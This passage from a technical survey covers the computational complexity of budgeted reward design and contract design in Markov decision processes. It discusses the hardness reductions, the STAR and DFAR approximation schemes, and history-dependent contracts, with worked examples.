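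The table has one row per state and one column per unit of budget. If costs have two decimal places, a budget of 0.7 needs 71 columns. If costs have 30 decimal places, the same budget needs about $7\times10^{29}$ columns, although the input is only slightly longer.

Rounding the values avoids this growth. Suppose there are $n$ states and the designer accepts a relative error of $\alpha$. We round every value down to a multiple of $\alpha v_{\max}/n$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest value. This loses at most $\alpha v_{\max}$ in total. If each state fits within the budget on its own, the best total value is at least $v_{\max}$, so the loss is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of it. A table of the lowest cost for each rounded total value has at most about $n^2/\alpha$ columns. For 100 states and an error of 1%, that is a million columns and 100 million entries. Since the costs stay exact, the design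 never exceeds the budget.

Ibarra and Kim published the first such scheme in 1975. The error-dependent term in its running time grows as $(1/\alpha)^4$. Later papers lowered this to $(1/\alpha)^2$, and *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lowers it slightly further, to $(1/\alpha)^{1.981}$. At an error of 1%, these terms are 100 million, 10,000 and about 9,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

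*On Strong NP-Completeness of Rational Problems* (Wojtczak, 2018) shows that the knapsack problem with fractional inputs is NP-hard even when all numerators and denominators are small. Ten costs whose denominators are the first ten primes have a common denominator of about 6.5 billion, so converting them to whole numbers makes the dynamic-programming table enormous. This can matter in reward design, where the costs are differences between Q-values and may involve probabilities such as 1/3 and 1/7. Wojtczak also shows that the problem can still be approximated closely.

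Rounding does not help with the hard instances for admissible policies, where even a poor approximation ratio is NP-hard to guarantee. The numbers in those instances are already at most polynomially large in the size of the covering problem, and the difficulty comes from rewards that influence many decisions at once. In the knapsack process, by contrast, each bonus affects one state, so a mistake loses the designer at most that state's value.

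### Budgets with shared bonuses

The knapsack reduction proves only that the budget problem is at least as hard as knapsack. Another reduction from exact cover by 3-sets shows that the problem is harder in processes where one bonus can influence several decisions.

The agent moves at random to one of $3k$ element states. The default action there gives no reward. For each set that contains the element, another action gives the agent a reward of $-1$ and the designer a reward of 1, and leads to that set's state. Rewards are undiscounted, and the designer has a budget of $k$ for bonuses. A bonus of 1 in a set state offsets the agent's loss from choosing that set in any of its three element states. Splitting the bonuses between set states and element states doesn't help, because every set the agent uses still requires a total bonus of at least 1.

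The designer can therefore pay for at most $k$ sets. The best value is 1 if an exact cover exists and at most $1-1/(3k)$ otherwise. For the two six-element examples used earlier, the best values are 1 and 5/6. An FPTAS run with relative error below $1/(3k)$ would distinguish the two cases in time polynomial in $k$, so the budget problem has no FPTAS for general MDPs unless P equals NP. Allowing slight overspending does not make the problem easier, since any budget below $k+1$ still pays for only $k$ sets. With larger sets, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best coverage unless P equals NP.

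Economists and computer scientists have found a similar divide in contract design, where a principal pays several agents for their work. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey, reports an FPTAS for any budget when the agents' contributions simply add up. If contributions overlap, so that each adds less when the others are already present, and each agent can combine several actions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation ratio under a budget. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a principal who approaches $n$ agents one after another. With enough possible actions and outcomes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above $1/n$ of the best value unless P equals NP, even if all the agents are identical.

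## Approximation schemes for trees and deterministic processes

The hard instances with shared bonuses combine two features: chance sends the agent to one of many states, and several of those states lead to the same later state. If a process lacks one of these features, the budget problem is still NP-hard, but a designer can approximate it closely in polynomial time. Ben-Porat and colleagues' STAR algorithm does this for trees with random transitions, where no two states share a successor. Their DFAR algorithm does it for deterministic processes, where states can share successors but each action has only one possible outcome. In both cases, the agent starts in a fixed state, acts for at most $H$ steps without discounting, and breaks ties in the designer's favour.

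### Setting bonuses one state at a time

In a random tree, every state except the start has exactly one parent, but an action can lead to any of several children with fixed probabilities. The knapsack process is a random tree.

As before, the smallest bonus that induces an action in a tree is the value the agent gives up by taking it. We call this the action's minimum bonus and write it as $c(s,a)=V(s)-Q(s,a)$, where $V$ and $Q$ are the agent's optimal values without bonuses.

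Bonuses further down the tree could make some actions in $s$ more attractive, and the designer would then have to recalculate the prices in $s$ for every possible design below it. Ben-Porat and colleagues avoid this with an indifference property: if the designer pays exactly the price of each action it wants, the best value the agent can obtain stays at $V(s)$ in every state.

The proof is by induction from the leaves up. Suppose the agent's best value is unchanged in all the children of $s$. Then every action in $s$ keeps its original value, apart from any bonus in $s$ itself. That bonus raises the value of the wanted action from $Q(s,a)$ to $V(s)$, and no other action is worth more. The agent's best value in $s$ is therefore still $V(s)$, and the wanted action attains it.

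For example, suppose the default action in $s$ is worth 5, and the designer prefers an action that is worth 4 and can lead to state $t$. In $t$, the designer wants an action that is worth 1 less than the best one. Each wanted action needs a bonus of 1, so the total is 2. Raising the bonus in $t$ to 1.5 would increase the agent's value there by 0.5. If the wanted action in $s$ always led to $t$, the bonus needed in $s$ would fall by 0.5 and the total would stay the same. If it led to $t$ only half the time, the bonus needed in $s$ would fall by 0.25 and the total would rise to 2.25. In a tree, offering more than the minimum bonus further down never reduces the total, so the sum of the minimum bonuses is the smallest budget that induces the policy.

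### STAR's budget table

STAR divides the budget into units of size $\delta$. For each state $s$ and each budget $b$, it calculates $U(s,b)$, the most the designer can earn from $s$ onwards if it may spend $b$ on bonuses in $s$ and below. With $G$ as the designer's reward function and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ as the children of $s$, the rule is

$$U(s,b)=\max_a\Bigl\{G(s,a)+\max_{b_1+\dots+b_k\,\le\, b-\lceil c(s,a)\rceil_\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}P(s,a,s_i)\,U(s_i,b_i)\Bigr\},$$

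where $\lceil\cdot\rceil_\delta$ rounds up to a multiple of $\delta$. The outer maximum covers only actions whose rounded price is at most $b$. For each of these, STAR sets aside the price and divides the remaining money among the children in the best possible way. The indifference property is what allows it to use the same price for an action whatever happens below.

STAR starts at the leaves and fills in each state's row once it has the rows of all its children. It then reads off the best design from the start state downwards. It offers the exact price of each selected action, although it budgeted for the rounded price.

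Rounding wastes less than one unit per state. A budget of $B+\delta|S|$ is therefore enough for STAR to consider every policy that the designer could induce with $B$. Setting $\delta=\alpha B/|S|$ gives the guarantee: with a budget of $B(1+\alpha)$, the designer earns at least the best value available for $B$. The running time is

$$O\Bigl(|A||S|\,k\,\bigl(\tfrac{|S|}{\alpha}\bigr)^3\Bigr).$$

With 100 states, five actions, three children per state and an error of 10%, this comes to about 1.5 trillion steps, ignoring constants. The cube arises because STAR works out how to divide the money afresh for each budget. If the designer adds the children one at a time, a single table per action contains the best division for every budget. This replaces the cube with a square and reduces the count to 1.5 billion.

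Ben-Porat and colleagues state the guarantee for every policy that is optimal for the agent under the new rewards. This claim is too strong, because the indifference property implies that the default policy is always one of those policies. The guarantee holds only if the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour or the designer adds tiny bonuses to break them.

They also adapt STAR to bonuses whose cost varies by state and action, by reserving budget for each bonus's cost instead of its size. The adapted version can spend more than necessary. Suppose the wanted action in the start state has a price of 1 and leads with certainty to a state with a single action. If a unit of bonus costs 2 in the start state and 1 in the next, placing the bonus in the next state is cheaper, but the adapted version always places it where the agent incurs the loss, which is the start state.

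### The knapsack example

In the three-state knapsack example, the costly actions have prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With a budget of 0.7 and units of 0.1, STAR does not have to round. Each value in its row for the start state is one third of the corresponding value in the last row of the knapsack table, because the agent reaches each state with probability 1/3. STAR therefore selects states 1 and 2, as before.

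Units of 0.2 show the effect of rounding. STAR now sets aside 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 for the three actions:

| Budget in the table | States with a bonus | Money set aside | Bonuses offered | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 3, and either 1 or 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 1.4 | All three | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.63 |

A designer with a budget of 0.7 can use only three whole units, so STAR misses the best design. With one more unit, STAR finds that design, and the bonuses still total only 0.7. In general, if STAR's bonuses total no more than $B$, the design is exactly optimal for $B$, because no design within $B$ can be worth more.

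The theorem would allow a budget of 2.7 here, since the process has ten states, including six terminal states. Only three of the ten offer a choice of action, so an extra budget of 0.6 would be enough. Designers can always leave out states with a single action when choosing the unit size.

### Why shared states break STAR

Suppose the agent lands in $s_1$ or $s_2$ by chance, and each state has an action that leads to $u$. STAR might allot 0.5 to $u$ when it fills in the row for $s_1$ and nothing when it fills in the row for $s_2$. A single design cannot do both, because the agent acts the same way in $u$ however it got there. If STAR allots 0.5 in both rows, it subtracts that amount twice, although the designer offers the bonus only once.

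The separate prices for $s_1$ and $s_2$ may now also add up to more than the designer needs to spend, because one bonus in $u$ can replace the bonuses in both states, as in the exact cover instances.

Treating each history as a separate state turns any process with a finite horizon into a tree. With two actions per state and two outcomes per action, ten steps produce $4^{10}$ final states, or about a million. The conversion also changes the problem, because a bonus in each history would count separately against the designer's budget.

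### Which paths the designer can afford

In a deterministic process, a policy takes the agent along a single path. Several paths may pass through the same state, but the agent follows only one, so it never reaches a state from two parents. The problem is still NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes' proof uses a deterministic chain of "take" and "leave" states, and Ben-Porat and colleagues give another proof by reduction from the problem of finding the shortest path whose total weight stays below a limit.

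In a deterministic process without cycles, the designer can induce a path with a budget of $B$ exactly when the agent loses at most $B$ by following that path instead of its default one.

Suppose bonuses totalling at most $B$ make the new path optimal, so that it is worth at least as much to the agent as the default path. Bonuses are never negative, so they cannot lower the value of the default path. The bonuses the agent collects on the new path must therefore add up to at least its loss from leaving the default path. The agent collects each bonus at most once, so this loss is at most $B$.

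For the other direction, suppose the loss is at most $B$, and let the designer pay the price of every action along the path. At step $t$, the price is

$$c(s_t,a_t)=V(s_t)-\bar R(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar R$ is the agent's original reward. When we add up the prices, all the $V$ terms cancel except the value of the start state. This leaves the value of the default path minus that of the new path, which is the agent's loss. The argument from the indifference property still applies, so $V$ stays the same in every state and each action on the path becomes optimal.

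The test fails if the process is stochastic. In the knapsack example, taking the costly actions in states 1 and 2 lowers the agent's expected reward by only $0.7/3\approx0.23$, but the designer must offer 0.7 in bonuses. Each bonus counts in full against the budget, even if the agent collects it only a third of the time.

It can also fail if the agent revisits states. Suppose an agent stays in one state for ten steps and can earn 1 or 0.9 at each step. To make it always choose 0.9, the designer needs only a single bonus of 0.1, which the agent collects ten times, although the agent loses 1 in total. Ben-Porat and colleagues handle cycles by copying every state for each step. The designer can then vary the bonuses from step to step, but each counts separately towards the budget, so inducing the same behaviour takes a total of 1. The conversion is therefore exact only if the designer's budget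 in the original problem also counts each step's bonus separately.

### A worked example with four paths

Ben-Porat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a process that lasts two steps. The agent starts in $s_0$ and can go to $s_1$ or $s_2$. From $s_1$ it can go on to $s_3$ or $s_4$, and from $s_2$ to $s_4$ or $s_5$. Ben-Porat and colleagues use these rewards:

| Move | Agent's reward | Designer's reward |
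|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ to $s_1$ | 5 | 2 |
| $s_0$ to $s_2$ | 4 | 3 |
| $s_1$ to $s_3$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| $s_1$ to $s_4$, or $s_2$ to $s_4$ | 3 | 0 |
| $s_2$ to $s_5$ | 2 | 2 |

This gives four paths:

| Path | Agent's value | Designer's value | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0, s_1, s_4$ | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| $s_0, s_1, s_3$ | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| $s_0, s_2, s_4$ | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| $s_0, s_2, s_5$ | 6 | 5 | 2 |

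With a budget of 1, the designer's best path goes through $s_1$ to $s_3$. A bonus of 1 on the action that leads from $s_1$ to $s_3$ makes this path worth 8 to the agent, the same as its default. The published example puts the bonus on an action in $s_3$, but the process ends there, so the agent would never collect it.

With a budget of 2, the designer can induce its favourite path by adding a reward of 1 to the move to $s_2$ and a reward of 1 to the move from there to $s_5$.

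### DFAR's table of value pairs

Real processes have too many paths to list. DFAR works backwards from the end. For each state, it stores pairs consisting of the agent's value and the designer's value from that state onwards. It discards a pair if another is at least as good for both parties and better for one.

In the example, the pairs for $s_1$ are (2, 1.5) and (3, 0), and those for $s_2$ are (3, 0) and (2, 2). Adding the rewards for the first move produces four pairs for $s_0$. DFAR discards (7, 3) because (7, 3.5) is better for the designer and no worse for the agent, which leaves (8, 2), (7, 3.5) and (6, 5). With a budget of 1, the agent's value has to be at least 7, so DFAR selects (7, 3.5), the qualifying pair with the highest designer's value. Finally, it retraces the path that produced this pair and adds the rewards needed to make the agent follow it.

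The table stays small if all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are multiples of some $\delta$. The agent's value then has at most $H/\delta+1$ possible levels, and DFAR keeps at most one pair for each. In this case DFAR finds an exact optimum, in time

$$O\Bigl(\frac{|S||A|H}{\delta}\log\frac{|A|H}{\delta}\Bigr)$$

for a process without cycles. The copies needed for a process with cycles add another factor of $H$.

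For other rewards, Ben-Porat and colleagues round both reward functions to multiples of $\delta$. Each step adds an error of at most $\delta$, so they allow a budget of $B+H\delta$ and guarantee a value at most $H\delta$ below the optimum for budget $B$.

Taken literally, this result uses bonuses that DFAR calculates from the rounded rewards, and these can fail. Suppose the agent chooses once between an action worth 0.19 to it, which earns the designer nothing, and an action worth 0.10, which earns the designer 1. The budget is 0.09, which is just enough to make up the difference, and $\delta$ is 0.1. If DFAR rounds down, both of the agent's rewards become 0.1 and the calculated bonus is zero. The agent knows its true rewards, so it takes the action worth 0.19, and the designer gets nothing.

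The designer can avoid this by using the rounded rewards only to select the path and the original rewards to calculate the bonuses. To keep the total bonus within $B+H\delta$, it should round the agent's rewards down and accept a path if its rounded value is at least the agent's true optimum minus $B+H\delta$. Rounding lowers a path's value by at most $H\delta$, so every path that requires at most $B$ in bonuses is accepted. A path's true value is at least its rounded value, so the agent's loss on any accepted path is at most $B+H\delta$.

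The designer's rewards also don't need to be rounded, because the number of stored pairs depends only on how many levels the agent's value can have. If the designer's rewards stay exact, the same table guarantees the full optimal value for $B$, and only the budget has to be relaxed.

### A test on random processes

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR, but not STAR, on 10,000 randomly generated processes. Each had a start state followed by five layers of ten states. In every state before the last layer, the agent could choose among ten actions, each leading with certainty to a different state in the next layer. The agent's and designer's rewards were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The researchers found the true optimum by a brute-force search through all the paths.

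With a budget of 1, DFAR's average value lay between the theoretical guarantee and the optimum at every precision tested. Without a budget, the designer earned 2.5 on average, as expected, because the agent takes five actions without regard to the designer's rewards, which average 0.5 each. Across budgets from 0 to 2 and precisions from 0.01 to 0.2, finer precision led to higher values, and the gap to the optimum narrowed as the budget grew.

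The test is a weak measure of DFAR's speed because each process has only $10^5$ paths, while DFAR's time bound at a precision of 0.01 is about 255,000 steps before the logarithmic factor. All the runs together took 15 hours on an ordinary PC, or about five seconds per process. DFAR would have a clearer advantage in longer processes. With ten layers, there are ten billion paths, but the same bound is only about a million steps. Independent random rewards may also be an easy case, since a designer can often find a path that is good for both parties. If the designer's interests were directly opposed to the agent's, each gain would require more reward.

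### When the budget is strict

A company that plans to spend 10,000 dollars on coupons may not mind spending 10,100, but a teacher with ten gold stars cannot hand out an eleventh. The teacher can stay within a budget of $B$ by running STAR with a budget of $B/(1+\alpha)$, but the guarantee is then relative to the best value for the smaller budget, which can be much lower. In the knapsack example, reducing the budget from 0.7 to 0.69 lowers the best value from 0.33 to 0.30. If only one action required a reward, and that reward were exactly $B$, any reduction in the budget would lower the best value to zero.

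Ben-Porat and colleagues call STAR an FPTAS even though it exceeds the budget. For the knapsack problem, the term usually refers to algorithms that respect the weight limit and lose a little value, like the one in *A Nearly Quadratic-Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (2023). *Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time* (2025) uses "weak" for schemes that relax both the limit and the value. These schemes can be faster.

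A designer with a strict budget can switch the roles of money and value. In a deterministic process without cycles, and with non-negative designer's rewards, this works as follows:

1. Calculate the lowest total price of reaching each state. Delete every action whose price, added to that total, exceeds $B$. The agent can continue from any remaining action at no further cost by following its default policy, so each remaining action lies on an affordable path.
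2. Let $g$ be the largest designer's reward among the remaining actions. The best value is then at least $g$ and at most $Hg$.
3. Round the designer's rewards down to multiples of $\alpha g/H$. This lowers the value of any path by at most $\alpha g$, which is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the best value.
4. For each state and each rounded value, store the lowest total price of a path that achieves it from there onwards. Choose the highest value at the start state with a price of at most $B$.

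The scheme still computes the required budget exactly, so its design never exceeds the limit. The design achieves at least $1-\alpha$ times the optimum. Each state needs at most $H^2/\alpha+1$ entries, which is 2,501 for $H=5$ steps and an error of $\alpha=1\%$.

This is the standard technique for the restricted shortest path problem, which asks for the minimum-cost path whose total delay stays within a limit. *An approximation notion between P and FPTAS* (2026) credits Hassin with the problem's first FPTAS, which Lorenz and Raz later simplified and improved. *Improved Approximation Schemes for the Restricted Shortest Path Problem* (Holzmüller, 2017) describes a simpler algorithm for graphs without cycles that keeps strictly to the delay limit and takes time proportional to $nm/\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $m$ the number of edges. A designer who wants to minimise a cost of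 their own, such as congestion on a road network, can use such algorithms directly by treating the price of each action as its delay.

Tolerating a small excess makes faster algorithms possible. The algorithm in *A Deterministic Near-Linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Restricted Shortest Paths* (Ashvinkumar, 2026) lets both totals reach up to $1+\alpha$ times their targets. Its running time is proportional to $m$ instead of $nm$, up to logarithmic factors, but also grows with $(1/\alpha)^9$. Ashvinkumar did not try to optimise this last factor, which is a billion at an error of 10%, so the method is more a theoretical advance than a practical one.

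Random trees also have an approximation scheme that stays within the budget. For each state, the designer stores the smallest budget that achieves each possible value, and rounds values down to powers of $1+\eta$. Adding up the contributions of $k$ children and the immediate reward takes at most $k+1$ roundings per level, so with $\eta=\alpha/((k+1)H)$ the total loss is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the optimum. Some values may be tiny because the agent rarely reaches their states, but rounding by a fixed ratio instead of a fixed amount keeps the table small, since the number of powers needed is polynomial in the length of the input and $1/\alpha$. As before, the designer's rewards must be nonnegative.

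In both classes, a designer can relax only the budget or only the value. This is not true of every incentive problem with a budget. For example, *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025) includes a hardness result for one-sided approximation in contract design.

The designer can also avoid overspending if the agent will give up a small amount of its own value to benefit the designer. Ben-Porat and colleagues adapt STAR to such an agent by rounding bonuses down instead of up and choosing the units so that the shortfalls add up to no more than that amount. The designer then stays within $B$ and earns at least as much as it could from an exact planner. In the knapsack example with units of 0.2, bonuses of 0.2 and 0.4 in states 1 and 3 would fit into a budget of 0.7. Each is 0.1 too low, so the agent would have to give up 0.07 in expectation, and the designer would earn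 0.47 instead of 0.33.

### General random processes

For processes with both chance and shared states, the exact cover instances rule out a comparable scheme unless P equals NP, even if the designer may slightly exceed the budget. *Robust Reward Placement under Uncertainty* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the designer places rewards within a budget without knowing which of several models describes the agent's movements. Guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best value is NP-hard in this problem unless the designer may use about ln *k* times the budget, where *k* is the number of models. For 20 models, that is about three times the budget.

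Later work on general random processes has used exact methods whose running time can grow exponentially. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) solves the budgeted problem with a mixed integer linear program, as Zhang and Parkes did, but looks for designs that still work if the agent breaks ties against the designer. Such a design exists if the designer can reach its best value, assuming favourable ties, without spending the whole budget. In the knapsack example, with a budget of 0.7, the bonuses for states 1 and 2 use the whole budget and leave both choices tied. With 0.75, the designer can add 0.025 to each bonus and make both costly actions strictly better for the agent.

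*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) also allows general random processes with a finite horizon, but its designer cannot see the agent's actions, so payments depend on the resulting states.

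## When payments depend on outcomes or on history

So far, the designer could attach a reward to each action. But an employer who sees whether a project succeeded, and not how hard anyone worked on it, can only pay for results. Economists call such a payment rule a contract. It sets one payment for each outcome the designer might observe.

*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, by Bollini and colleagues, studies contracts in an undiscounted Markov decision process that lasts $H$ steps. In state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ at a cost of $c(s,a)$, and the process moves to a new state $s'$. The designer sees the new state but not the action, earns $r(s,s')$ and pays the agent $p(s')$, which cannot be negative. The agent plans ahead to maximise its total payments minus its costs. The designer knows all the costs and probabilities and wants to maximise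 its total rewards minus its payments. It has no fixed budget, so it does not face a knapsack problem. If it could also see the agent's actions, its problem would reduce to ordinary planning.

### Paying for results leaves the agent a surplus

Suppose an agent can work hard at a cost of 1/2 and succeed for certain, work a little at a cost of 1/8 and succeed half the time, or do nothing. Success is worth 2 to the designer. If the designer could see the effort, a payment of 1/2 would be enough for hard work. A designer who sees only success has to choose a payment $p$ with

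$$p-\tfrac12\ \ge\ \tfrac12p-\tfrac18,$$

so $p$ must be at least 3/4. The agent ends up with 1/4 more than its cost. The minimal bonuses for visible actions in a tree left no such surplus.

Bollini and colleagues add a decision before this one. The agent can first prepare, which costs it 1/4 and is worth 1 to the designer, or skip preparing at no cost. The intermediate state reveals which it did, but both routes lead to the same work state.

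If payments can depend only on the current state and step, the designer does best by paying 1/4 for preparation and 3/4 for success, which gives the designer a value of $1-\tfrac14+2-\tfrac34=2$. A designer who can use the history pays nothing for preparation, and pays 3/4 for success only if the agent prepared. The agent's surplus of 1/4 from the work state then covers its cost of preparing, and the designer's value rises to 2.25.

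This gain exists only when actions are hidden. When actions are visible, bonuses that don't depend on history can already induce any policy at the lowest possible expected payment.

### One payment for agents who arrive by different routes

Payments that ignore history are also harder to optimise. Bollini and colleagues prove that, for some constant $\delta>0$, it is NP-hard to find state-based payments that achieve at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible value, even if the payments can vary by step.

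They reduce from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the fewest places on a map such that every road has a chosen place on at least one end. Each place has a work state like the one above, except that success is worth 1. The agent starts on a random road with probability 0.9 and at a random place with probability 0.1. From a road, it can stop or travel to either end. Traveling costs the agent 1/4 and earns the designer 1/4.

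At each place, the designer has two sensible options. A payment of 3/4 for success leads the agent to work hard, which gives the designer 1/4 and the agent a surplus of 1/4. A payment of 1/4 leads the agent to work lightly, which gives the designer 3/8 on average and the agent no surplus. The high payment earns the designer less from agents who start at the place, but it also persuades agents who start on the roads to travel there. Each of these travelling agents is worth 1/2 to the designer, including the reward for the journey. If neither end of a road offers the high payment, an agent who starts on that road is worth at most 3/8.

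The designer therefore wants a high payment at one end of every road, at as few places as possible. With $k$ such places out of $n$, the designer's value is $0.4875-0.0125\,k/n$. If three places lie in a row, joined by two roads, the best choice is to put the high payment at the middle place, which gives a value of 0.4833.

In these instances, paying 3/4 everywhere is worth 0.475, which is always within 2.6% of the optimum. The instances therefore do not show that state-based payments are hard to approximate roughly. The theorem rules out algorithms that can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but one that guarantees a loss of at most 5%, for example, might still exist.

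A designer who can base payments on history does not need to solve a covering problem. The designer pays 3/4 to agents who arrived by road and 1/4 to those who started at the place, and gets a value of 0.4875 on every map.

### Summarising the past in a promise

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the designer cannot list a payment for each. Bollini and colleagues replace the history with a single number, the promise $\iota$. This is the agent's expected total payments minus costs from now on, if it follows the designer's recommendations.

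At each step, the designer uses the current state and promise to choose a contract $p$, a recommended action $a$, and a new promise $\iota'(s')$ for each possible next state. These must keep the current promise:

$$\iota=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\bigl[p(s')+\iota'(s')\bigr]-c(s,a).$$

The recommended action must also be at least as good for the agent as any alternative $\hat a$:

$$\iota\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P(s,\hat a,s')\bigl[p(s')+\iota'(s')\bigr]-c(s,\hat a).$$

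The designer may also randomise its recommendations, and then has to keep the promise only on average. In the example with preparation, the promise in the work state is 1/4 if the agent prepared and 0 if it did not.

One number is enough because later payments affect the agent's earlier decisions only through the total it expects from them. If two histories lead to the same state at the same step with the same promise, the designer can follow both with whichever continuation is better for itself.

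The algorithm computes a payment rule by working backwards from the last step, with promises restricted to a grid. For each state and promise, it stores in a table the most the designer can earn while approximately keeping the promise. The table resembles STAR's, but is indexed by the amount owed to the agent instead of the remaining budget. The algorithm solves a linear program to find each entry, and rounding the new promises to the grid introduces a small error.

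With a grid spacing of $\varepsilon/(4H^2)$, the agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ in total by disobeying the recommendations. If it obeys, the designer earns at least the optimal value. For payments below a fixed cap, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the process and $1/\varepsilon$.

### Making the agent's obedience exact

An agent that can gain $\varepsilon$ by disobeying might do so, and the designer could then lose much more than $\varepsilon$. Bollini and colleagues prevent this by replacing each payment with

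$$p'(s')=(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)\,p(s')+\sqrt\varepsilon\,r(s,s').$$

The change gives the agent a share $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the designer's net earnings. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen had used the same idea for contracts with a single decision.

The loss is small for the following reason. Let $U$ and $D$ be the expected totals of the agent and the designer under the old payments, if the agent obeys. Suppose that the agent prefers some other behaviour under the new payments, and let $U'$ and $D'$ be the totals for that behaviour under the old ones. The agent's preference means that

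$$U'+\sqrt\varepsilon\,D'\ \ge\ U+\sqrt\varepsilon\,D.$$

Under the old payments, the agent could gain at most $\varepsilon$ by disobeying, so $U'\le U+\varepsilon$ and therefore $D'\ge D-\sqrt\varepsilon$. The designer keeps a share $1-\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $D'$, so if its rewards are at most 1 per step, it ends up with at least $D-(H+1)\sqrt\varepsilon$.

The designer then recomputes the agent's best response and recommends that instead. This step is fast because the agent's own planning problem is easy. The resulting rule is exactly incentive-compatible, meaning the agent cannot gain by disobeying. The bound on the loss holds however the agent breaks ties.

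The bounds are too loose for this method to be practical as it stands. For a process with ten steps and a loss of at most 0.1, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.00008. Even if no payment exceeds 1, the grid then has about 48 million promises for each state and step.

### Why a simpler dynamic program gives a different answer

*Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies almost the same model and presents a polynomial-time algorithm for payments that don't depend on history. This seems to contradict the hardness theorem.

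Their dynamic program also starts at the last step. For each state and action, it solves a linear program to find the cheapest contract that makes the agent take that action. In each state, it selects the action with the highest net value to the designer and records what the designer and the agent will earn from that state onwards. It then moves back one step and treats these values as fixed. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, it solves 1,000 small linear programs.

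The difference comes from commitment rather than foresight, since the agent is farsighted in both models. The dynamic program sets the payment at each state to whatever is best for the designer once the agent is there. This rules out a payment that is higher than is best at that point but gives the agent a reason to go to that state.

On the map with three places, the dynamic program pays 1/4 for success everywhere, because 3/8 is more than 1/4. It then has to pay another 1/4 to make agents travel:

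| What the designer can commit to in advance | Best value on the map | Computation in general |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each payment must be best when the agent reaches the state | 0.375 | Polynomial |
| Payments that depend on the state and step | 0.4833 | NP-hard, even to approximate very closely |
| Payments that depend on the history | 0.4875 | Polynomial for any desired additive error |

Wu and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that the designer commits at the start, and they define the optimal contract as the best of all state-based rules it could announce. The map is a counterexample. Their proof keeps the later contracts fixed at each step, so it establishes optimality only for a designer who makes a new choice in every state. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this requirement explicit by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the designer's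 payments must be optimal from every state onwards. Bollini and colleagues point out that this requirement rules out threats.

The agent's foresight still matters, because a threat works only if the agent considers later payments. If the agent looked just one step ahead, the principal would lose nothing by choosing contracts state by state.

The designer may find it hard in practice to commit to withholding payment from an unprepared agent. If such an agent reaches the work state, the designer can earn 1.25 by paying for success anyway, but earns nothing by carrying out its threat. An agent that expects the designer to give in will skip the preparation. The designer can therefore achieve the higher values only if it can bind itself, for example through an enforceable agreement.

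In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) find similar difficulties when the designer acts in the process itself instead of paying. A leader announces a policy, and a follower responds optimally, breaking ties in the leader's favour. Their joint actions determine both players' rewards and the next state. Rewards are discounted, and both players see the state but not each other's actions. Finding the leader's best policy is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state.

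Dibangoye and colleagues also prove that backward induction can fail here, even if it uses the follower's correct long-term values. One example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or to end the game by claiming the larger share of a growing pot. Backward induction ends the game immediately, giving the leader 1 and the follower 0, although it is possible for the leader to get 2 and the follower 4.

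Their own method lets the leader use its history. For each partial leader policy, it keeps the set of situations the follower's responses could have produced, along with both players' rewards so far. If two situations give the same probabilities for the current state, it drops one when the other is at least as good for both players and better for one. DFAR discards pairs of values by the same rule. The rule preserves the leader's best value, but the sets can grow rapidly with the number of steps.

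### An agent that is only nearly optimal

The repair that gives the agent a share of the rewards protects the designer from disobedience that benefits the agent. An agent might also make small mistakes that leave it worse off. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this for a single decision with $n$ actions whose costs and outcome probabilities the designer knows. The agent may take any action that is less than $\delta$ worse for it than its best one, and the designer plans for whichever of these actions is worst for the designer. Admissible policy teaching uses a margin to model the agent in the same way, but in this single-decision setting an optimal contract can be computed in polynomial time.

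The algorithm tries every pair of actions $a^*$ and $a^\delta$, where $a^*$ is the agent's best response and $a^\delta$ is the action within the margin that is worst for the designer. For each pair, every action $a$ must meet at least one of two conditions:

- The agent's payoff from $a$ is at least $\delta$ below its payoff from $a^*$.
- The designer's payoff from $a$ is at least its payoff from $a^\delta$.

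Checking every way of assigning these conditions to $n$ actions would require solving $2^n$ linear programs. But payments only move money between the two parties, so under any contract their payoffs from an action add up to its expected reward minus its cost, which we call the action's joint value.

If the joint value of $a$ is low, a contract that gives the designer enough from $a$ necessarily gives the agent little, so only the agent's condition matters. If the joint value is high, only the designer's condition matters. The dividing line is the agent's payoff from $a^*$ plus the designer's payoff from $a^\delta$, minus $\delta$. After sorting the actions by joint value, the algorithm needs one linear program for each of the $n+1$ positions of this line. For ten actions, that makes 1,100 linear programs in total. (The published program assigns the two conditions the wrong way round, which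 leaves it without a feasible contract, but the argument works once they are swapped.)

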